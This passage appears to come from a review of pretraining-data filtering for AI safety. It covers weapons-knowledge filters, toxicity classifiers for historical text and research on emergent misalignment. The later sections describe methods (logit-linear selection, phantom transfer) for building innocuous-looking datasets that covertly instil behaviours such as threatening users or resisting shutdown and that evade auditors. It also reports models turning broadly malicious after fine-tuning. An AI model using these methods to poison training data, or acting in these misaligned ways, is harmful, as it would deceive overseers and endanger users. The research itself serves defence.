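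To measure recall on the web, the team would have had to label a random sample of the documents that passed the filter, which would be a lot of work if relevant documents were rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of those roughly 375 million documents was relevant. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one relevant document, while the model would train on about 37,500, more than the number of papers in the WMDP collection.

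Llama labelled only about 11% of the flagged web documents as relevant. If the 75,000 are typical of what the list flagged, and Llama's labels are roughly right, the list removed about eight harmless web documents for every relevant one. That precision is far below the 44% to 58% in the tests, where relevant documents made up more than a third of the total.

### How the trained models scored

Testing the models gives better evidence of what the filters missed, because a model trained on many relevant pages should be able to answer questions about them.

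WMDP-Bio has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models could also all answer 405 questions without seeing the question. The team removed those 405 from the multiple-choice test. They also used a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. It calculates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, and the most likely one is taken as its choice. The general score in the table is the average of four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. All figures are percentages.

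| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

On the cloze test, every filtered model scored about as well as random guessing would, so the web text that the list missed was not enough to teach a model of this size the answers. This is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove, and a larger model might learn more from the missed text. The test may also favour this list, because the questions come from the same collection of papers as the listed terms.

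Adding the classifier did not lower the biology scores any further. It ran after the list, so it could only save harmless text that the list had flagged. With the classifier at both stages, the general score was 57.4%, compared with 55.5% for the list alone.

That gain is less solid than it looks because more than half of it comes from a single test, Lambada, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage. Lambada scores also varied for other reasons: the unfiltered model got 47% in this comparison and 52% in another part of the same study. The classifier also roughly halved the number of documents removed in the final stage, which is firmer evidence.

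Even with the classifier, the filter removed plenty of harmless text. The classifier's threshold was deliberately low, so it confirmed even documents it scored as very unlikely to be relevant. The removed pages that were examined included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Most of the examined removals from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes.

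In a blog post about the work, O'Brien and colleagues argue that such losses matter little. Removing about a tenth of the data barely changed scores on most general tests, and they came to see filtering too little as a more common problem than filtering too much. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to preserve average ability. But a filter can remove most of what a model would have learned about a small subject without changing its average score. The four general tests would not show whether a model knew less about the pandemic's effect on the economy, or about the women whom the Shutterstock list removes.

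### Fine-tuning and knowledge in the prompt

The filtered models were hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from papers the filter was meant to exclude, and the models improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's activations on unwanted subjects, wore off quickly under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. They think obtaining good data would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

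Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The team had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the collection. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they saw only the question, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

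This limit is serious for a model that can search the web, because the filter doesn't affect what the search returns. In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien worries that "companies are treating filtering as a robust solution" and expects aggressive filtering not to hold up as models improve. The same limit could be useful for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer could give trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive biology and give everyone else the same model without the database.

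### Knowledge and propensity

Other teams had less success when they used filtering to make models better behaved. In 2025, Maini and colleagues, in *Safety Pretraining*, and Li and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. After further training to refuse harmful requests, these models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suspected that a model needs to have seen some harmful behaviour to avoid it.

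O'Brien's team compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers. When the prompt contained examples of a model complying with harmful requests, the filtered model was much more likely than the unfiltered one to follow those examples.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Knowledge, in their sense, is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. A model that has never read which mutation had a certain effect in an experiment can't easily work it out. A propensity, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with any request, doesn't depend on particular facts. A model can acquire it from all sorts of text, and a few examples are enough to bring it out.

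The evidence fits this explanation but does not isolate it. The biology models had four times as many parameters, and the team had not fine-tuned them to chat, so the two sets of experiments differ in more than the kind of harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini's team also had harmful text rewritten in a safer form, so the results do not show the effect of removal alone. The rewritten text still covers the harmful subject. A cleaner experiment would use one model design and filter out a body of facts in one case and a type of behaviour in the other.

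If the explanation is right, it also helps explain how well a crude word list worked. Laboratory techniques are hard to describe in detail without technical terms, so those terms are a fairly reliable sign of this kind of knowledge. Cruelty and deceit have no such vocabulary. Even for technical knowledge, the words are an imperfect sign, because a model may piece a fact together from several documents that each look harmless.

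### Filtering single words, and training against what was removed

A document filter must keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to preserve the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. In the more effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict the marker.

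Their classifier reads the words on both sides of a token before judging it because, as they point out, whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security depends on the context. To get training labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into features that each tend to respond to one subject. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not only the last word.

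Filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to biology ability. The difference grew with model size. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model.

The classifier was wrong about 11% of tokens, judged by labels that were imperfect. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text, because a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But removing more text made the models worse at everything.

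Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't noticeably refuse more of the others. So missing knowledge did not make refusal harder to teach, whereas missing toxic text apparently had. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to distinguish words it had been trained on from words it had not. That would not work for toxicity, because a model trained on filtered data has still seen the words of an insult in other contexts. However, the model trained on filtered documents learned refusal badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

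Anthropic has tried filtering on actual weapons knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while useful abilities did not suffer. A summary of the paper gives the accuracy as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after, so if guessing scores 25%, the models went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8.

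Two-thirds of the measured ability therefore remained. The classifier may have missed harmful documents, or the models may have learned the answers from pages it was right to keep. The score alone doesn't show which, and the second problem would be harder to fix. Anthropic has since warned that some knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses may be so closely tied to general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. That includes Anthropic's own newer approach, which stores such knowledge in parts of the model that the developer can switch off.

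In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the documents that a filter removes in training. They also used medicine as a stand-in. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, totaling 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

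The researchers measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion parameters, the model with only document filtering needed 0.10 million tokens, and the one with the reverse steps needed 2.09 million. That is about 20 times as many, but only 0.01% of the amount used in the model's pretraining.

These numbers look very different from the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, which may improve as soon as the model picks up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien's team tested whether models knew specific facts. Resistance to fine-tuning on one measure is therefore weak evidence of resistance on the other.

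Glarou and Jaggi did not test how their method performs with better or worse classifiers, but they explain why classifier errors would matter more than in ordinary filtering. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the reverse steps counteract it only if their effect carries over from other documents. If the classifier wrongly ranks a harmless document among the most medical, ordinary filtering would only remove it, but their method trains the model to be worse at predicting what it says.

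## Genre and period as signs of harm

A document's genre and age are also rough signs of harm. Forums contain a lot of abuse. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026), which lists everyday words that have become insults, draws most of its modern text from about 50 million posts on extremist forums. Research papers contain technical details that someone could misuse, and science fiction often depicts machines that turn on their makers. Old newspapers contain the prejudices of their time. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a dataset of them and warns users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes.

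Generalisations about harm in a genre or period are accurate enough to help a curator decide what to check first, but not what to remove, because every genre and century includes both harmful and harmless writing.

### Modern classifiers and old text

Common Corpus is a large multilingual collection of public-domain text for training language models. Most of it dates from the 18th and 19th centuries, and much of it comes from scanned pages that software converted to text, misreading many characters. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to filter the collection with a public toxicity classifier trained on modern web text.

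The classifier gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to a Bible passage about which foods people may eat and what share of the harvest they must set aside for God. It gave 0.97 to a French text about church bells, with long inscriptions in capital letters. Another high-scoring text contained advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a report on the US census. It included the words "fear, hate and strike" and "army", which the reporter used only to describe the number of census takers.

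Arnett and colleagues suspected that the classifier was reacting to archaic language in the first case, capitals and misread characters in the second, and individual words in the third. These explanations are plausible, but the examples don't test them. A simple test would be to rescore the bell inscriptions in lower case. The examples also don't show how often such mistakes happen.

There is separate evidence that old-fashioned prose is difficult for modern models. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM only on text from 1700 to 1913. They compared it with modern models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept only questions about fairly timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, and then had Claude rewrite some of these in older prose, so that baking cookies might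 become baking biscuits at the hearth.

Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% accuracy on the rewritten questions, while TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. If the rewritten questions had simply been harder, both models should have done worse. A model larger than Qwen3-4B, which is small, might lose less accuracy.

Longpre and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect over much shorter periods in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the pretraining data and how it was filtered. Models did worse on test material from a different time than their pretraining data, and fine-tuning did not make up the difference. Developers often build a filter's classifier by fine-tuning a model pretrained on modern text, so adding labelled examples from old books may fix only part of the problem.

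### Prejudice in polite language

Old newspapers seldom used openly offensive language. Franzese and colleagues point out that editorial standards largely confined it to rare direct quotations. An insult may therefore be someone else's words, while the newspaper's own prejudices appear in ordinary, respectable prose.

One of the newspaper texts that Arnett's team labelled by hand describes the high society of the Osage, a Native American people, as "considerably diluted with Indian blood" and calls the Osage a vanishing race that is "not dying off, but marrying off". The annotators gave it the highest score for racial bias, although its tone is light and its remarks about the Osage contain no insults. Another text, about learning Chinese, compares the role of Mandarin at court with that of Latin among "civilized nations", which implies that China is not one.

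A word list would miss both of these remarks. It would also remove harmless text, because some words that are now mainly insults once had an ordinary use. In one set of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch", all referring to female dogs or other animals.

### Celadon and the labels behind it

Arnett and colleagues then built Celadon, a classifier for historical text. It scores each text from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: violence, and bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. A text scores 0 if it objectively mentions a stereotype or a violent act, 1 if it implies a bias, 2 if it clearly expresses one, and 3 if it promotes hatred or calls for violence. The annotators disregarded slurs so that a text would not score highly just for containing one.

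Llama 3.1 used this scale to label two million samples in nine languages, and the team trained Celadon on about 641,000 of them. Celadon can label 100,000 samples in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours. The team tested Celadon against Llama's labels on another 133,000 samples. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dimension | Training samples that scored 0 | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
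|---|---|---|---|
| Race or origin | 93.4 | 95.1 | 73.4 |
| Gender or sexuality | 92.7 | 95.5 | 71.4 |
| Religion | 87.8 | 93.1 | 72.9 |
| Ability | 97.9 | 98.5 | 69.7 |
| Violence | 63.8 | 79.9 | 74.5 |

The plain accuracy figures are misleading because most texts score 0. If the test samples had about the same mix as the training samples, a program that scored every text 0 for ability would be right about 98% of the time, almost as often as Celadon. Arnett and colleagues therefore prefer weighted accuracy, which accounts for how common each score is. Celadon's weighted accuracy is 70% to 75%. When it is wrong, it usually gives a score close to Llama's.

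But Llama's labels may be wrong too. The team checked them against human labels for only 15 texts, all from US newspapers, although the two million samples include books and eight other languages. The team could not afford more human checks.

Even these few human labels are inconsistent. One text reports a fight between four Native American men and people in a grocery store. The paper gives its human score for origin bias as 0 in one part and 2 in another. Llama, given no examples to follow, scored the same text 3 for racial bias, while the annotators scored it 0.

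Llama and the other models the team tried were also very sensitive to any description of violence. More than a third of Celadon's training samples scored above 0 for violence. Celadon may therefore have learned from Llama some of the oversensitivity that the team wanted to avoid.

The team adds up a text's five scores. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the text to remove the toxic content. If the total is between 4 and 6, or is 3 from a single dimension, the text stays in the data with a content warning. No dimension can contribute more than 3 points, so Llama rewrites only texts that score on at least three dimensions. A text that promotes racial hatred and nothing else stays in with a warning, and so does one that also calls for violence, because its total is only 6.

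Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. Keeping some toxic text, clearly marked, may also be useful. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at recognising it, so a developer who removes all such text may end up with a model less suited to building the next filter.

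### Old words and present-day standards

Larger language models judge old text much better than the classifier that flagged the Bible. In *LLMs as Annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 2,090 excerpts from Dutch newspapers published between 1890 and 1941. The models had to judge whether one highlighted term in each excerpt was contentious by today's standards. On the 1,254 excerpts where all the human annotators agreed, both models matched the experts' labels 99% of the time. On the full set, with the prompt the researchers selected for further analysis, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of annotators on 84% of the excerpts and Llama 3 on 79%.

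With that prompt, most of the errors were false alarms. GPT-4o flagged about 14% of the excerpts that most people had found acceptable, and Llama about 22%. Both models often flagged the Dutch word for "headhunter" where it named a type of knife, and the word for "primitive" where it described the condition of a plantation. Both words can be offensive when they refer to people, but in these excerpts they did not.

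The models were less likely than people to flag some words that have changed their meaning. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble with historical change, but at least some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. "Marron" can mean an escaped slave, but it also has an older sense, "brown", and "homo" in some of the excerpts meant "human". A model is right not to flag "marron" when it means "brown", and the researchers acknowledge that the annotators may not have known the older senses.

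Franzese and colleagues were more concerned about the opposite error, in which language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been offensive. To avoid this when compiling their list, they used a model at one stage to judge whether a word had both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning, showing it only the dictionary definitions and not the word. They began with 21,263 candidates and ended with 19 words, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". These 19 words have 117 senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory.

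### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers want a model to learn the attitudes in old text. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* describes a family of models called Ranke-4B, trained only on text written before a chosen date. The models are meant to reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period without the influence of later events. Removing the prejudice from the training data would make such a model less accurate as a historical tool. Leaving it in could make a general-purpose chatbot worse, so whether a document is harmful depends partly on what the model is for.

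Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model of this kind, with 13 billion parameters and trained on pre-1931 text. They warn that the model reflects the values of its sources and can offend users. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about TypewriterLM and plan to add safeguards to future releases. Neither warning includes measurements, so it is hard to know how much prejudice these models have learned or how readily they express it.

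The developers of these models also have to filter out modern text, and these filters have the same weakness as filters for harm. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of Polish text from before 1918. Its developers removed 3,733 documents, many because they contained signs of a later date, such as "Hitler" or "copyright". Afterwards, no remaining document contained any of the strongest markers, but that result was guaranteed, just as O'Brien's word list could not miss any of the web documents it had already flagged. *Wieszcz-XIX* acknowledges that later text without modern vocabulary or references to its own date still gets through.

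Luo and colleagues discovered one such gap because TypewriterLM had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They found that their filter had accepted later volumes of a long-running publication because its catalogue entry gave the date of the first volume. They suspect that some social values from after 1913 also got through. These would be harder to find than a law, which has a name and a date that researchers can ask about, because researchers would have to get the model to express modern attitudes and then judge its answers.

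### Research papers and the risk of learning the genre

Period can mislead a classifier when its training examples are too modern, and genre can mislead it when too many of them come from one genre. O'Brien and colleagues had the genre problem with their biology filter because almost all of their labelled data came from scientific papers. If most of the harmful examples are papers and many of the harmless ones are not, the classifier can learn to treat abstracts and citations as signs of harm. It would then flag harmless papers and pass dangerous instructions in a chatty blog post.

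This is why the team added papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The harmless papers have to be rewritten too, because if only the dangerous ones appeared as exams, the exam format would become a sign of danger.

Harmless biology papers in their original form are also useful, for the same reason as the harmless confounders among the memes. But rewritten papers keep many technical terms, so a classifier could switch from relying on genre to relying on those terms.

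### Stories and research about hostile AI

The worry with writing about AI is that a model might imitate it. Many novels, news stories and research papers describe AI systems that deceive people or seek power. A model trained on them and then told it is an AI assistant might predict that it should behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Alignment Pretraining*. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers do not want.

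To test the idea, the researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different data. One model learned from unfiltered text. For another, they used a two-stage blocklist to remove documents about AI in general and documents that portray intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining documents so that both models trained on the same amount of text.

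Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems that chose a misaligned action, while the other's described AI systems that chose the aligned action in similar situations. Other language models wrote both sets, nearly 15 million documents in all, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

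The team then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no corresponding documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Questions covered by synthetic documents | Other questions |
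|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered with the blocklist | 31 | 22 |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Filtering helped, so writing about AI apparently does affect how a model answers. But the unfiltered model chose the aligned action slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, so it had not learned to be hostile. Adding documents about misaligned AI also made little difference, and none on questions the documents did not cover.

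The last two rows provide the best evidence about genre. Both sets of synthetic documents were about AI and came in the same kinds of genres, including science fiction, but they differed in what the AI did and why. The model trained on the misaligned documents gave misaligned answers 51% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the aligned documents. A filter that removes science fiction about AI, or all discussion of AI, would remove the helpful documents along with the harmful ones. When the team combined the aligned documents with the blocklist, which removed over 9% of the data, the model did about as well as with the aligned documents alone.

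The experiment doesn't show which genres caused the effect of ordinary writing about AI, because the blocklist removed them together. Tice and colleagues suspect that technical research on AI safety contributed, as well as fiction. If they are right, a paper that warns about deceptive AI could have the same effect as a story that celebrates it, since both describe an AI that deceives. The distinction between use and mention, which is important for hate speech, might then matter less for what a model learns about itself.

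All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, which included examples of safe behaviour. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, compared with 9% for the model that had learned from aligned examples. The questions were multiple choice, and a model might behave differently when it can act.

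The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up giving fewer misaligned answers than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later. This fits the earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. It also means that even a curator who perfectly understands a story about a hostile machine can't assume it will make the finished model worse.

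## Harm that no single training document contains

A filter that scores training documents one at a time can only stop a harmful dataset by finding harmful documents in it, and there may be none. Training on harmless examples can give a model a harmful behaviour that no example shows. The behaviour comes from what the examples have in common and how the particular model generalises from them, so reading each document more carefully doesn't reveal it.

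When a guest's allergy, a dish's ingredients and a seating plan are on three separate pages, someone who reads all three can work out the danger. Harm from training data can be harder to detect, because even someone who read the entire training set might not know what a model would learn from it.

### How small effects add up

If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, the log-odds of that answer are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Log-odds are convenient here because the small effects of many training examples add together on this scale.

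In a hypothetical example, a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 1% of the time. Each of 1,000 harmless-looking training examples raises the log-odds of that answer by 0.01.

| Examples trained on | Log-odds | Probability of the dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.00% |
| 1 | −4.59 | 1.01% |
| 100 | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 5.40 | 99.6% |

Nobody would notice the effect of one example, but all 1,000 together make the dangerous answer almost certain.

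Even a filter that measured each example's effect exactly would struggle to isolate the 1,000 examples. Suppose ordinary examples also shift the log-odds, by normally distributed random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. About 42% of them would then raise the log-odds by more than 0.01, so a threshold low enough to catch the 1,000 examples would remove those too.

The total shift is much easier to detect. The random shifts from 1,000 ordinary examples largely cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a sum of 10 would stand out. However, a developer would have to know which answer to measure. Real training is also more complicated, because the effect of one example can depend on the others.

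### Old bird names and other harmless facts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to name birds. Every answer was one of 208 now-obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Afterwards the model behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds.

An obsolete bird name is harmless on its own. But all 208 answers fit one simple explanation, that the speaker lives in the 19th century, and the training apparently made the model more like such a speaker in general.

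The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained two small open-weight models on 600 examples with the old names, and at most 10% of the models' replies to general questions showed a 19th-century persona.

Betley's team also produced a harmful persona this way, by fine-tuning a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify him. The model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

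A filter that read each fact separately would have no reason to remove any of them. Someone who read all 90 together might well recognise the man, so auditing whole datasets would help in this case. It would help less with the bird names, because a reader could easily see that the names were old without expecting the model to start talking as if the telegraph were new.

### Wrong advice and malicious answers

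In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. In later experiments with various models, as many as half of the answers were misaligned.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

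The team then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions on other matters and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malice towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned, but both kinds of wrong advice greatly increased misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

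Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the scoring. The researchers did not count satirical or absurd answers as misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. But even if the two kinds of advice are equally damaging, the subtle kind is a bigger problem for filters because they are more likely to miss it.

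Some of these documents could do harm on their own, since bad medical advice can hurt a person who follows it. A filter with enough domain knowledge could find the errors, but it would probably rate them by the damage they could do to a reader, and a wrong tip about tyre pressure looks trivial on that measure. Nothing in the tip suggests that training on thousands of similar ones could make a model recommend crime.

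Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical words. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment and called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. So the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned to represent.

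*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why a model doesn't just learn to give bad advice about cars. General misalignment fitted the training data better than the narrow behaviour did, and it was less affected by small disturbances to the model. Training therefore tends towards general misalignment unless it also penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour, in which case the model can learn the narrow behaviour.

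Fine-tuning on human-written answers had a weaker effect. Those models became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent, or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is some reason to doubt that ordinary human mistakes do as much damage as thousands of generated ones.

Misalignment also appeared when an automatic grader rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers during training. A developer can't filter these answers beforehand, because the model writes them as it trains.

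### Traits carried by unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that has no meaningful connection to it. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, the student, trained on those lists and came to prefer owls too. The trait can also be harmful. Anthropic reports that a student trained on a misaligned teacher's written reasoning can become misaligned, even when the reasoning itself is aligned.

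A teacher model can pass on a trait through a list of numbers only if the student starts out as the same model. The same list can therefore pass on the trait to one model and not to another, so no one can tell from the list alone whether it is harmful. In the earlier notation for harmful meaning, *H*(*x*, *c*), the context *c* has to include the model that will train on the text.

This requirement also limits the danger. The mechanism should pose little risk to a developer who trains on number lists from an unrelated model, and more to one who trains a model on output from another version of itself.

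*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests two methods from 2026 that produce similar effects with more ordinary data. One is logit-linear selection, from Aden-Ali and colleagues, which selects a subset of an existing dataset without changing its text. The dataset consists of pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labelled. Each selected pair correlates only slightly with some trait, but the correlations add up, much like the shifts of 0.01. Models trained on such subsets have acquired a favourite animal, a different language and an evil persona. A developer who had approved every example in the full dataset would have no grounds to reject any in the subset.

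Phantom transfer, from Draganov and colleagues, starts with answers from a teacher model that has the trait. A keyword filter and a language model then remove every answer that mentions or hints at the trait, but the remaining answers can still pass it on to a model trained on them. This is more direct evidence against document filters than logit-linear selection, because both filters targeted the right trait.

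Neither logit-linear selection nor phantom transfer works for everything. Ye and colleagues tried logit-linear selection on eight new behaviours, and it succeeded for only four. However, they used a version for ordinary question-and-answer data, while the method was designed mainly for pairs of answers. Phantom transfer worked best at changing preferences.

### Thousands of ordinary-looking datasets

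Until recently researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets like these, most of them made by hand. Ye's team, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, automated the search in order to study the problem on a larger scale. They released 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers and each linked to one of eight target behaviours:

- giving instructions for self-harm
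- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- talking like someone from the 19th century
- acting distressed
- preferring academic careers
- siding with the Trisolarans, a fictional alien race

The researchers wanted datasets that changed a model's behaviour, looked like ordinary training data and gave no hint of the change. They used four methods, including logit-linear selection and phantom transfer, to produce 9,119 candidates. They trained a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model on each candidate, then asked it between 75 and 96 questions. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers. The researchers kept a dataset if the model showed the behaviour clearly more often than before training and in at least three answers.

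Many of the datasets looked as natural to an automated judge as real training data, unlike the flawed code from the original work on emergent misalignment. In one dataset, the questions are everyday and unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

The team also trained five other models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five. However, most effects were modest, and some datasets did not have the same effect when the team repeated the training. A set of 150 examples is also far smaller than what a developer uses, so the effect might disappear in a larger mix of data.

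### Can people or models predict the effect?

If the harm belongs to the whole set, an auditor could read the set and predict what a model would learn from it. Ye and colleagues tested how well machine-learning researchers do this. Twenty-five took part, and the team excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 each read eight datasets and, for each one, chose from the list of eight behaviours, making 168 predictions about 64 datasets in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did the same task.

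Many datasets changed more than one behaviour, so the team counted a prediction as correct if it named any of them. Random guessing would then score 50% on average, up from 12.5%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions under both ways of scoring.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset changes | 50 | 63 | 86 |
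| Only the target behaviour | 12.5 | 21 | 57 |

The researchers did only a little better than guessing. They worked quickly, with a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset, and usually looked at only the ten examples shown at first. A professional auditor with a full day might do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% is less impressive than it looks, because when it didn't name the target behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown". About 67% of the datasets in the study increased that behaviour, so an auditor who always gave this answer, without reading any data, would have scored higher than the researchers. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning simply made the trained model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with a disclaimer or a refusal. The 57% for the target behaviour is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could infer something from the data,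 since always giving the same answer would score only 12.5%.

These results support using language models as auditors, provided that they read whole datasets and have to predict the effects. Most semantic filters instead classify each document as harmful or not.

The results for the full collection are less encouraging. Three versions of GPT-5.6 each picked the target behaviour from the list of eight, and all three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. A real auditor would have no such list, and when Claude Opus 4.8 named four possible side effects without one, none of its guesses matched the target for 19% of the datasets. Both figures somewhat overstate the failures, because an auditor that correctly predicted a different side effect counted as wrong. Larger models were not reliably better.

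Part of the search favoured datasets whose effects an automated judge failed to predict, so the 20% miss rate is a poor guide to ordinary data. It is closer to an estimate of how often an auditor fails when someone is trying to get data past it. An attacker who could practise against the final auditors might fool them more often, since the search never used those models and its judge was a smaller one, Gemma 4.

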